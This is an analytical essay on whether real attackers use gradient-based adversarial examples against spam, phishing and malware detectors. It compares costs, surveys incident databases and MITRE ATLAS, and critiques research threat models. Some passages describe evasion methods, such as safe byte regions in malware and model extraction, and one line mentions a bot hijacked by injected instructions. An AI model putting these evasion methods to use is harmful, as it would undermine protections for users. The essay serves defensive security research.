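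Tiny changes to an input are also more useful to an attacker when software makes the decision alone. An ad blocker hides an advertisement or leaves it, and Gmail's router picks a scanner, without anyone checking the result, so a tiny change can be enough. Such a change helps much less if doubtful cases go to an analyst, who will recognize a fake bank page however the detector scored it, or if a police officer looks through fifty candidate faces.

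Attackers have a harder time guessing a change that works when the changes they can make are limited. An advertisement has to keep its label, and a cloaked photo has to remain one its owner wants to post. The image spammers and the advertisers on Tieba had far more freedom, and they used it. With malware, the attacker can change many bytes but only in certain places, so a gradient is useful for finding a change that works within those places, even if the number of changes doesn't matter.

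Extracting a model and writing the attack takes a lot of work, but the attacker only has to do it once. The work makes sense for an ad network that can put one perturbation on thousands of pages, or for someone selling a tool to many phishers, but not for a person with a single page to put online. The target also has to stay the same long enough to make the work worthwhile. Chrome's older filter got new weights every day, though its rules changed less, and Gmail's defence removed the benefit of attacking the public model without Google having to withdraw the model.

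## Why would a capable attacker choose the cheaper method?

Many attackers who used simple tricks had the skills for harder ones. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) describes Facebook's opponents as well funded, with skilled full-time staff and control over hijacked accounts and networks of infected computers. An engineer's account of a year spent fighting spam, published by Facebook (2012), adds that spammers very often have day jobs in computer security. They usually started an attack on a Friday night, which took no money or knowledge of the filter but meant that the attack was well under way before the engineers opened their computers on Saturday.

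A company has some reason to portray its opponents as skilled. Even so, these accounts make lack of skill a poor general explanation for why attackers use simple methods, and cost is a better one.

### The cost of one success

Suppose an attacker spends F on setting up an attack and makes N attempts before it stops working. Each attempt costs v, and a fraction p of them succeed. The attacker spends F + Nv in total and gets Np successes, so:

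cost per success = (F/N + v) / p

F covers work such as obtaining a model and writing software, and v covers sending a message or replacing a banned account. In an invented example, a simple trick costs $50 to set up and works 5% of the time, while an optimized attack costs $20,000 to set up and works 80% of the time. Each attempt costs one cent with either method.

| Attempts | Cost per success, trick | Cost per success, optimized attack |
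|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.20 | $25.01 |
| 10,000 | $0.30 | $2.51 |
| 128,000 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.04 |

At 10,000 attempts, the set-up cost adds half a cent to each attempt with the trick and $2 to each attempt with the optimized attack. Even if every optimized attempt succeeded, each success would cost $2.01. The two methods cost the same per success at 128,000 attempts. Beyond that, the trick still costs at least 20 cents per success because 19 of every 20 attempts fail, while the cost of the optimized attack keeps falling toward a minimum of just over one cent.

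An attacker can sometimes earn more by using the method that costs more per success. With 10,000 attempts, the trick produces 500 successes for $150, and the optimized attack produces 8,000 for $20,100. The extra 7,500 successes cost $2.66 each, so an attacker who can't make more attempts should pay for the optimized attack if each success earns more than that. Someone after a few valuable bank accounts might be in that position. Most spammers aren't, because a single spam post is worth very little when, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, hardly anyone buys fake sunglasses.

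Simple changes can have a low success rate in practice too. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors. The more realistic attacks reduced the detectors' performance by only 3% to 10%, and the most realistic ones had no significant effect on some detectors. The team still considered these attacks a threat because they take so few resources.

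### How retraining limits the number of attempts

Spammers have to post in large quantities to make money, which would favour the optimized attack if filters never changed. But N counts only the attempts an attacker can make before the defender responds. Suppose the attacker in the example sends 10,000 messages a day, and each retraining defeats both methods, so the attacker must pay the full set-up cost again. If the defender retrains weekly, each success costs 21 cents with the trick and 37 cents with the optimized attack. If the defender retrains every 30 days, each success costs 20 cents with the trick and 10 cents with the optimized attack. The optimized attack has to survive for about 13 days to be cheaper.

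However, an attacker may be able to reuse much of the original work. If adapting the optimized attack to a retrained filter costs $2,000, and a new trick again costs $50, the two methods break even at 8,000 attempts, less than a day's messages. The effect of retraining therefore depends heavily on how much of the set-up the attacker can reuse.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a July 2022 Twitter discussion, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, that the main effort in an optimized attack is not the optimization itself but building a tool that can produce many different malicious files with no obvious pattern in common. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool.

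This was a bet by someone whose company sells antivirus software, and defenders aren't always so quick. The trick with strings from a video game still worked on Cylance's home edition after the company had released a fix. Battista Biggio replied that researchers like him had only set out to show that some designs were much less secure than others, not to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin was thinking of large-scale attacks, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker, who may need to succeed only once and won't mind if Sophos blocks the method the next day.

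Academic reviews have often left out retraining. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes two earlier assessments of attacks on network monitoring for not considering that modern models keep changing.

Attackers who exploit ordinary software flaws face a similar choice. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) show mathematically that a large fixed cost of developing an exploit leads attackers to delay building and using new ones. They support this with evidence from two million attack signatures, the patterns that identify known attacks. The paper does not study machine learning, but the same reasoning applies, because an attacker whose old method still works gains little by developing a new one.

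### From a change in features to a working file

Part of the set-up work is a step that the standard optimization problem leaves out. Many detectors first reduce a file or a stream of network traffic to features, such as the file's size or the number of packets in a connection. The attacker can use a gradient to find which way to move each feature, but then has to produce a real file or traffic stream that has those features and still does its job.

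Sometimes no real input matches the feature values that a gradient attack produces. For example, a detector might record a connection as 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. A gradient attack might change the first two values to 12 packets and 4,800 bytes but leave the average at 500. No traffic can match all three numbers, because 4,800 bytes in 12 packets average 400. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* gives such correlations and constraints as one reason why gradient attacks on network monitors are infeasible.

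Malware is hard to alter without breaking it. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, warn that one misplaced byte will most likely corrupt the program. They describe an earlier method in which a learning program tried sequences of changes and received a reward whenever a file evaded the detector. The method needed thousands of queries, and because the changes could break the malware, it also had to run each new version in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing programs.

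Demetrio and colleagues avoid the sandbox by allowing only changes that are safe by design. Every Windows program, for example, begins with a section left over from the older DOS system, most of which can hold any bytes. An attacker can also add bytes at the end of the file or in gaps between its parts. An optimizer then chooses what to put there, using either gradients or pieces copied from harmless programs. Some of the altered files also got past commercial antivirus products. The team put these methods into a software library with a command-line tool, so others can use them without repeating the work. Published tools like this reduce F, so an optimized attack becomes worthwhile after fewer attempts.

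Simple evasion mostly avoids the problem because the attacker edits the real file, message or page from the start. In the malware track of the 2020 MLSEC contest, attackers had to get 50 malicious programs past several detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners got all 50 past every detector by embedding each one in another program. One of those detectors had won the contest's defence track. It combined known malware signatures with machine learning and had an extra layer meant to catch people who probed it repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers wrote that complex methods existed but known, simple ones were enough.

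### Four layers at Facebook

An attacker also has to get an input to the model. On Facebook, a picture that breaks the rules has to pass three other layers of checks before it reaches the models that judge its content. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's parent company, describe these layers as follows.

| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | Scripts, bots and rapid repeated queries |
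| Access | Whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like a normal user | Spam, fake engagement, mass copying of data |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks the rules | Nudity, hate speech, terrorist material |

Each layer can combine simple rules with several kinds of model. The last layer, where deep networks matter most, mainly handles small-scale violations by real users.

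The earlier layers remove a huge number of abusive accounts. *Deep Entity Classification*, a set of slides by Xu, Goossen and colleagues on how Facebook detects these accounts, reports that the company took down 1.3 billion in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. But it also estimates that 5% of monthly active users were abusive accounts, so many got through.

This arrangement limits what an attacker can gain by getting past the last layer more often. Suppose that 10% of a spammer's posts survive the first three layers and a blurred picture gets past the last layer half the time. Then 5% of the posts succeed. A perturbation that always got past the last layer would raise this to 10%, but so would better accounts that doubled the share surviving the first three layers. The spammer could buy or steal such accounts without knowing anything about the model. The advertisers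 on Tieba and Weibo did much the same when they posted from hijacked accounts.

Facebook's system gives attackers feedback that is unreliable as well as slow. If one layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to block it, another may quietly reduce how often the account can post. A separate component then determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait. Identical posts can lead to different responses for reasons outside the spammer's control.

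Apruzzese and colleagues call some machine learning systems invisible because the people affected may not know that a model is involved. An attacker running an optimized search needs reliable answers from the system. If the search took 1,000 queries, each depending on the answer to the last, and each answer took a day, it would last more than two and a half years. Using a surrogate model would avoid most of the queries, but the attacker would first have to work out what to copy.

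More layers don't guarantee security. The phishing detector that struggled with blurred logos in July 2022 also combined several models. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer who posts rarely and carefully imitates a normal user is harder to catch. They accept that the activity layer will miss such spammers because they expect few to put in so much effort for so little return. Their reasoning follows the cost formula, which holds only for attackers who want money from many small successes.

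### Work factor

Security engineers call the effort needed to defeat a system its work factor. The term is familiar from Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), although Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* notes that the two thought it applied only "imperfectly" to computers. An engineer can calculate how long it takes to try every four-digit code, but not how long someone will take to find an unknown flaw.

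*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to machine learning. The team, most of them at Microsoft, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and tried to break them. The flaws they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Even with complete knowledge of the software and models, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the team recommends that a system stop accepting inputs from someone who has sent several bad ones.

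Evtimov and colleagues want defenders to raise the cost of any attack, not only the optimized one. In the invented example, if a defence raised the optimized attack's set-up cost from $20,000 to $200,000, the attacker would keep using the trick, which would still cost 30 cents per success. Blocking the cheapest method sends attackers to the next cheapest. When Facebook got better at blocking self-XSS, in which a spammer persuades people to run harmful code in their own browsers, the spammers switched to malicious browser extensions.

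A defender can also raise the cost of each attempt. Jonathan Gross, an engineering manager quoted by Facebook (2015), said that attackers abandon unprofitable campaigns. The company had therefore made developer accounts scarce, required more verification and worked to detect spam sooner. In the formula, scarce accounts increase v and faster detection reduces N.

These two measures have opposite effects on the choice of method. If each attempt in the example cost $1 instead of one cent, each success over 10,000 attempts would cost $20.10 with the trick and $3.75 with the optimized attack. The two methods would cost the same per success at 1,280 attempts instead of 128,000. More expensive attempts raise costs for both attackers, but much more for the one who fails more often. Most spam would be unprofitable at these prices, but an attacker with a target valuable enough to continue would have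 a new reason to invest in a higher success rate.

### Who minds a visible change?

Gradient methods are especially good at finding small changes, but many attackers don't need the change to be small. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who must get an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past software that compares it with the original broadcast. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates have filmed a television screen and hidden films inside 360-degree videos. These changes are far larger than the standard problem allows, and they take almost no effort.

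Gilmer and colleagues make a similar argument about road signs. Papers on small perturbations often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not transfer to the model in the car. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down.

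The argument applies well to an attacker who wants one crash soon and doesn't care who notices the damage. It applies less well when the attack has to last. Every driver can see a fallen sign, and a road crew will soon put it back. An alteration that people mistake for dirt or graffiti might stay for months and affect only the cars whose model it fools. If a fallen sign stayed down for one day and an altered one stayed up for 100 days, the second attacker could spread the set-up cost over 100 times as many passing cars. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be usable for longer and easier to deny, but they treat this as an advantage, not a requirement.

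Deniability is the weaker of these two reasons, because crude methods can provide it too. Someone who loosens a sign's bolts before a storm can blame the wind. Lasting concealment is harder to achieve with crude methods, because whatever makes a sign unreadable to a car usually makes it unreadable to drivers too.

Even then, the altered sign has to fool a moving car. Ivan Evtimov helped design stickers that made a model misread stop signs, and Gilmer and colleagues describe those signs as far from subtle. In later work on deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues found that physical adversarial objects were unstable on video. The model's output was close to the attacker's intended answer in some frames and far from it in others, so a car that compares successive frames might detect the inconsistency.

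Malware authors often want lasting concealment too, but small changes don't necessarily provide it. To stay hidden, they need to keep analysts from recognizing the method, and a thousand files altered by the same optimizer may share a pattern that exposes them all, as Berlin's bet implies.

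## Could gradient-based attacks have happened without being noticed?

Computing gradients can take a lot of resources, which explains why an attacker might not do it, but the evidence that attackers didn't is mostly the lack of recorded cases. They may not have had access to the models, or they may have been able to use gradients but not needed to because simple tricks worked. Some may also have used gradients without anyone noticing.

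Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident they could trace to a gradient-based attack, but they admit they can't prove there were none. For their search to find an attack, someone had to notice that a system made an error, work out that a calculated input caused it, and tell outsiders. The database then had to include the case, described in words that matched the search terms.

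If each of these steps happens half the time, the search would find only 1 attack in 32. It would have an 85% chance of finding none if there had been five attacks, and a 5% chance if there had been 94. These odds are invented, but the example shows how easily a keyword search could miss a small number of attacks.

### Six databases and six incidents

Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, describe a broader search, which they made in November 2023. They looked through four collections of AI cases, including the AI Incident Database, and two general collections of security flaws and cyberattacks. A case counted only if it met four conditions: a reliable report described a real event, someone had deliberately exploited a weakness, the result was demonstrable harm, and the weakness was in an AI component. Six cases met all four:

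- Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting hateful messages.
- People made small changes to posts with false claims about COVID-19 to get them past Facebook's filters.
- People uploaded many different versions of a suicide video to TikTok.
- Twitter users took control of a bot by giving its language model new instructions.
- Fraudsters got past face recognition in a Chinese tax system and obtained $77 million.
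- Someone replaced a component that PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, depends on with malicious code.

None of the six summaries mentions a computed perturbation. The Facebook and TikTok cases look like the simple evasion that spammers had practised for years. The PyTorch case hardly meets the fourth condition, because the attacker tampered with ordinary software and didn't need to exploit a model.

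Another 27 cases met three of the conditions fully and the fourth in part. Most of them were demonstrations by people without malicious intent. For eight more, the databases had too little detail to decide.

The databases were patchy. The AI Vulnerability Database, the only one of the four AI collections intended to document vulnerabilities, had fewer than 50 entries, and one of those contained little more than placeholder text. Tuovinen and Halunen found no relevant cases in the two general security collections. They suggest that they may have searched for the wrong keywords, or that security specialists may not recognize some weaknesses in AI as vulnerabilities. They think the real-world impact of such attacks was probably still small, but expect that unreported cases and reports they missed lowered their count.

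### What 100 phishing pages can rule out

The phishing pages of July 2022 are better evidence than a database search because researchers examined the attacks themselves, not reports of them. They studied 100 pages closely and could not identify any as optimized. The strength of this evidence depends on how well they could recognize an optimized page.

Let q be the share of evasive pages that phishers had optimized, and d the probability that the researchers recognize an optimized page when they see it. Each page in a random sample then has a probability qd of being a recognized optimized page. The chance of finding none in n pages is:

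P(none) = (1 − qd)^n

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest share that is still compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence:

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d, or roughly 3 / (nd)

| Chance of recognizing an optimized page (d) | Upper limit on the optimized share, from 100 pages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |
| Below about 3% | No limit |

If the researchers recognized every optimized attack, 100 pages would be enough to show that such attacks were rare, at most about 3% of pages. If they recognized only one in ten, almost a third of the pages could have been optimized, and it would take about 1,000 pages to lower that limit to 3%. Nobody has measured the recognition rate for these pages. Two people judged screenshots by eye, and they might easily have counted a page with a visible optimized pattern among the eight with patterned backgrounds.

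The formula also assumes that the pages are independent. Phishers copy and reuse designs, so 100 pages might come from only 20 phishers, each using the same method every time. In that case n is 20, and even perfect recognition would only show that fewer than 14% of the phishers optimized their pages.

A bigger problem is that the sample left out every page that the detector misclassified with high confidence. Suppose that phishers made 900 simple evasive pages and 100 optimized ones. If half of the simple pages but only 5% of the optimized ones received low-confidence scores, the analysts would receive 450 simple pages and 5 optimized ones. The optimized share would fall from 10% to about 1%, and a random sample of 100 of the pages sent to analysts would have about a 30% chance of containing no optimized ones.

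Optimized pages may or may not leave the detector uncertain, depending on how the attacker searches. A search for the smallest change that works stops just past the threshold, so it makes sense to look for its results among the pages the detector is uncertain about. But projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss as far as the cap on the change allows, which can take a page well past the threshold. A phisher who can't see the detector's score also has good reason to go well past it, to leave a margin for error.

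The study of pornographic advertisements on Tieba and Weibo supports a stricter limit because its researchers tested how well they could catch optimized images. Their system caught 196 of the 200 they made, so d was about 98% for images of that kind. About 1,550 of the advertisers' images had evaded all four detectors, and none looked like a subtle optimized example. If the images were independent, subtle optimized examples made up less than 0.2% of the images that evaded all four detectors. But most of the images were variations on shared pictures, so the true limit is higher. The limit also doesn't apply to visible perturbations.

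### What traces would a calculation leave?

Apruzzese and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove whether an attacker made an evasive input using gradients or an educated guess, so they call for better forensic methods for attacks on machine learning. An investigator could look for traces in the input and in the attacked system's records.

Suppose a phisher alters a 10,000-pixel logo using the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel in the direction that raises the detector's loss. An investigator with the genuine logo can subtract it from the altered one to recover the change. They can then compute the detector's gradient for the genuine logo and count the pixels where the change and the gradient have the same sign. Random noise would match at about 50% of the pixels, give or take one percentage point, so even a 55% match would be far too high for noise. The phisher's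 change would match at almost every pixel.

This test needs the original image and the version of the model that was running at the time. The match would be weaker if the phisher had used a surrogate model, and compressing or resizing the logo could remove much of the match. Even a strong match wouldn't prove that the phisher had calculated the change, because blurring a logo also tends to change it in ways that hurt a detector, just as pasting a news story into spam lowers a filter's spam score. The investigator would therefore have to compare the suspicious logo with ordinary blurred logos as well as with random noise.

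Some methods would be almost impossible to tell apart afterwards. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a random search that could produce the same kind of file as the paper's gradient attack, such as a PDF with a dozen strange bytes in a comment. The gradient shortens the search, but nobody can tell from the finished file alone how long the search took.

*Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) also describes training a second model to recognize adversarial inputs before they reach the main one. This could point investigators to suspicious inputs, but false alarms would be a problem. If a phishing detector processed 300,000 pages a month and the second model wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 3,000 false alarms to check. The July 2022 sample suggests only about 200 of that month's uncertain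 pages showed any sign of evasion, simple or optimized.

System records are most useful for detecting attackers who don't have a copy of the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the current version of the catalogue of attacks, notes that the victim may be monitoring the queries that black-box optimization needs. An attacker with a copy can create and test inputs offline, where the victim is unlikely to notice, and then use a working input against many devices that run the same model. The most effective attacks therefore leave the fewest traces in the victim's logs. A company may be able to see who downloaded the model, but the download doesn't show what they did with it.

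### Why a victim might say nothing

Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that some victims cover up incidents to protect their reputations, and that other reports may exist only in security organizations' internal databases. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combines earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. It finds that even published accounts leave out so much about the company and its AI application that nobody can thoroughly investigate the attackers' motives.

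Many victims of gradient-based attacks may never learn that they were attacked this way. A spam filter makes mistakes every day, and its owner can add a missed message to the training data without asking how the spammer wrote it. A message with words the spammer found using a surrogate model would look much like one with words the spammer guessed.

Security companies, on the other hand, have a strong reason to publicize new kinds of attack. Several news sites reported that TrickBot and Emotet contained text from news stories, although nobody knew whether the trick worked. The first confirmed gradient attack by criminals would have attracted far more attention, and researchers had been looking for one. The lack of any announcement is therefore some evidence that such attacks were uncommon, at least where someone could have recognized them, but much weaker evidence that there were none.

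In September 2024, MITRE launched a website for sharing reports of AI incidents. The site may improve later records, but it came too late to collect reports of most attacks from before 2022 while the evidence was fresh.

### Eight "real-world" cases

Records can also overcount attacks by treating demonstrations as incidents. Raff and colleagues checked for this. They started with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS and removed those that had no other detailed source or relied on human effort alone. They then added well-known research that others had described as "practical" or "real-world", which gave them eight cases. They didn't tabulate who was responsible or what harm resulted, but their descriptions support the following answers.

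| Case | Who was responsible | Malicious harm | Computed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless strings that hid malware from Cylance | Security testers | None | No |
| Emails that scored well on Proofpoint's filter | Security testers | None | Words found by searching a surrogate |
| Copy of a translation service's model | Researchers | None | No |
| Exposed code and data from a face recognition service | The service, through a badly configured server | None confirmed | No |
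| Sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Researchers | None | Yes |
| Sound that fools a speaker recognition system | Researchers | None | Yes |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax system | Criminals | $77 million | No |
| Copying of Google's search results by Bing | Microsoft, according to Google | None apparent | No |

Only the tax fraud was malicious, did clear harm and depended on a weakness in a machine learning system. The criminals used stolen photos to make deepfakes (realistic fake videos) that responded to the system's checks as a live person would. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the fraud. Microsoft denied copying Google in the way Google described, and neither company needed machine learning for what it did.

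Researchers made both of the perturbations that were clearly computed, and both had practical drawbacks. The hat sticker worked much less well on other face recognition models, and anyone watching could see that the wearer was hiding something. The sound seemed to work only in a room of known size, with a fixed distance between the speaker and the microphone.

The selection favoured computed attacks because the team left out purely human efforts and added prominent research. It still contained no computed attack by anyone with malicious intent.

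### How MITRE now labels the evidence

MITRE has since made it easier to tell research from crime. In September 2025 it began to label each technique in ATLAS by the strength of the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
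- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

Visitors to the website can now filter the catalogue by these labels, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. In the July 2026 release, white-box optimization, black-box optimization and transfer from a surrogate are all labelled "Demonstrated". Manual modification, in which an attacker changes an input by hand, possibly by trial and error, is labelled "Realized". MITRE's assessment agrees with the older evidence from spam and phishing.

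MITRE groups all four methods under "Craft Adversarial Data" and labels this broader category "Realized". Someone who checked only the category might conclude that criminals had used gradients, but manual modification is the only one of the four with evidence of real use. "Demonstrated" means only that MITRE has no confirmed malicious case, and MITRE's database, like any other, has gaps in reporting.

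Case studies cause similar confusion. *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes a red-team exercise, although its title suggests an outage. The testers logged in with a valid account, copied a model and its training data, and used white-box optimization to create their inputs. Yet EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, counts 57 case studies in ATLAS and calls them all "real-world".

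### Not used, not needed or not seen

The best explanation for the lack of recorded cases probably depends on the kind of target. Attackers may not have used gradients against network monitors, which outsiders can't inspect or query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reported a lack of concrete evidence in May 2026, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues rather than conducting a new search. Raff and colleagues also think nobody has observed white-box attacks in the wild probably because they are difficult. They cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

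Phishing attackers probably didn't need gradients, because blurring or removing a logo was enough to make a commercial detector's output uncertain.

Unnoticed attacks are most plausible in malware, where an attacker can buy antivirus software, study it offline and change bytes that no person will look at. But Raff and colleagues point out that packing, which disguises a program's contents using widely available tools, is easier for criminals.

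Researchers could test directly for unnoticed gradient-based attacks, because security companies keep old malware. A company that also kept its old models could check whether files from before 2022 contain edits that match those models' gradients more closely than ordinary padding does. As with the phishing pages, the result would mean little unless the researchers also planted optimized files of their own in the collection and counted how many the test found.

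## What should robustness research assume about attackers?

Anyone who tests a defence must first decide what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Records of past attacks aren't enough to decide this, because gradient attacks may have gone unnoticed and future attackers may have better tools. Most researchers have assumed that the attacker knows a great deal about the model but can change its input only slightly, and critics object to both assumptions.

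### Five sets of permitted actions

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they may submit.

| Permitted input | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Starts from a given input and may make only changes that nobody can detect | No compelling one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Starts from a given input and may change it visibly if the content survives | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
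| Non-suspicious input | May submit anything that a person would take for a real input | Walking past a camera and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | May submit anything that carries the payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | May submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The right assumptions about an attacker depend largely on whether the attacker has to start from a particular input. Someone pirating a video of a fight does, because viewers want to see that fight. A spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch, so there may be no original message to measure changes against.

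In the standard optimization problem, which comes closest to the first row of the table, researchers draw an input at random from a dataset and allow only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable change would often help, but an attacker who couldn't find one could make a more visible change or start from a different input. For example, a driver who wants to avoid fines from traffic cameras gains little from subtly altering a number plate, because a person may review the photo. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photos also stops the reviewer from reading it.

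That search dates from July 2018. The ad blockers that Tramèr and colleagues attacked later that year come closer to the first row, because a publisher has to hide an advertisement's label from software while keeping the label clear to readers. But readers never see the unaltered advertisement, so the altered version only has to look normal.

### What a norm leaves out

The cap ε, which is meant to keep changes hard to notice, doesn't match what people see. In a white picture of 100 by 100 pixels with a vertical black line one pixel wide, few people would notice if the line moved one pixel to the right. But the move turns 100 pixels from black to white and another 100 from white to black. If white is 1 and black is 0, this change has a max norm of 1 (the largest possible), an L0 norm of 200, and an L2 norm of √200, or about 14.1.

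An attacker could instead leave the line alone and paint a black rectangle of 10 by 20 pixels on the white background. Everyone would see the rectangle, but it also changes 200 pixels by 1. It is therefore the same size as moving the line in all three norms, so any cap that forbids the rectangle also forbids moving the line.

Gilmer and colleagues use the one-pixel shift to show that the standard problem forbids many changes that people would hardly notice. Raising ε would allow these changes but also conspicuous ones. A change with a small enough norm is always invisible, but one with a large norm may be hard to see too.

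### Eighty-eight papers

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 published at four security conferences in 2019–2021. Seventy-eight considered only deep learning, although companies also use simpler models such as decision trees, some of which have no gradient to compute. Nearly 80% tested a model on its own, without the steps that prepare its input or act on its output. Some papers attacked systems in real use, but none of those systems was hidden from its users the way Facebook's spam filter is.

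Three papers gave an attack's cost in money. One priced the projectors needed to fool an object detector, some of which sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two priced their queries, which came to a few dollars. The count excludes machine learning conferences, which published many of the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticized.

The 88 papers also used the same terms for different attackers. One paper's "white-box" attacker knows the training data, while another's doesn't, and a third paper calls much the same attacker "gray-box". One "black-box" attacker starts with ready-made models for the same task, while another has none. Two defences that withstand "black-box attacks" may therefore have faced very different attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop these terms and state, for each part of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

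They also argue that a threat model must cover the whole system. An attacker who knows a network's weights but not how the system prepares its input has limited knowledge of the target. Attackers can also succeed even when the model answers correctly. In one attack that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, a picture turns into a different one when the system shrinks it, and the model correctly labels what it receives. In another, researchers projected a human figure in front of real self-driving cars. The cars stopped, as their developers intended them to for a pedestrian.

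Their other main position is that a defence is worth building if it costs less than the harm it should prevent. The designer first judges how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's costs with the likely gain, then combines that likelihood with the possible damage to estimate the risk. Even a high-impact attack may not justify a defence if nobody is likely to attempt it. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to count human work as a cost, and suggest estimating it from the dated versions of an attack's code, though they call this method imperfect.

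The weak point of this approach is estimating how likely an attack is. A company that relies on recorded incidents will underestimate the likelihood of attacks that victims seldom recognize. Estimating the attacker's costs avoids some of this problem, because a company can work out what an attack would cost even if it has never seen one.

### What companies let outsiders do

Whether an attacker can inspect or query a model depends on what its owner allows. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI whether outsiders could access a project's training data, model, inputs and outputs. The survey ran from April to July 2023.

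Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could both inspect and query, as white-box evasion requires, so white-box attackers are possible but uncommon in this sample. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system that outsiders could query, which is enough for black-box attackers to try their methods.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

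| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is too generous to attackers, since most of the attacks need a query count that only 4.8% of respondents allow. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. The last three rows with a number add up to 24.1% of respondents who allow at least 1,000 queries, more than half of the 44.4% who allow any. The typical published attack is therefore impractical against systems with tight limits, but those are a minority of the systems that outsiders can query.

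Research on poisoning was further from practice. Most of the papers that Grosse and colleagues compared assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 10.7% of respondents took a comparable share of their data from public sources. However, 48.1% said they adapted third-party models, and an attacker who can get the same original model can more easily build a surrogate.

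The survey records the access that practitioners knew about. A developer could truthfully answer that a model inside a browser wasn't public, even though researchers copied Chrome's phishing model from the computer's memory. Only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in security, so the percentages may not hold for spam filters or malware detectors.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Even where outsiders can attack a model, its owner may have better options than making it robust. The best-known method, adversarial training, adds attacked inputs to the training data as the model learns. Raff and colleagues point out that this can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and that the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They set out the trade-off as follows, leaving out the cost of training:

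c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of errors per input for an ordinary model, and the right side is the same for a robust one. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The equation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while attacks fool the robust one only as often as ordinary inputs do. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

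z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The required accuracy changes greatly if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes.

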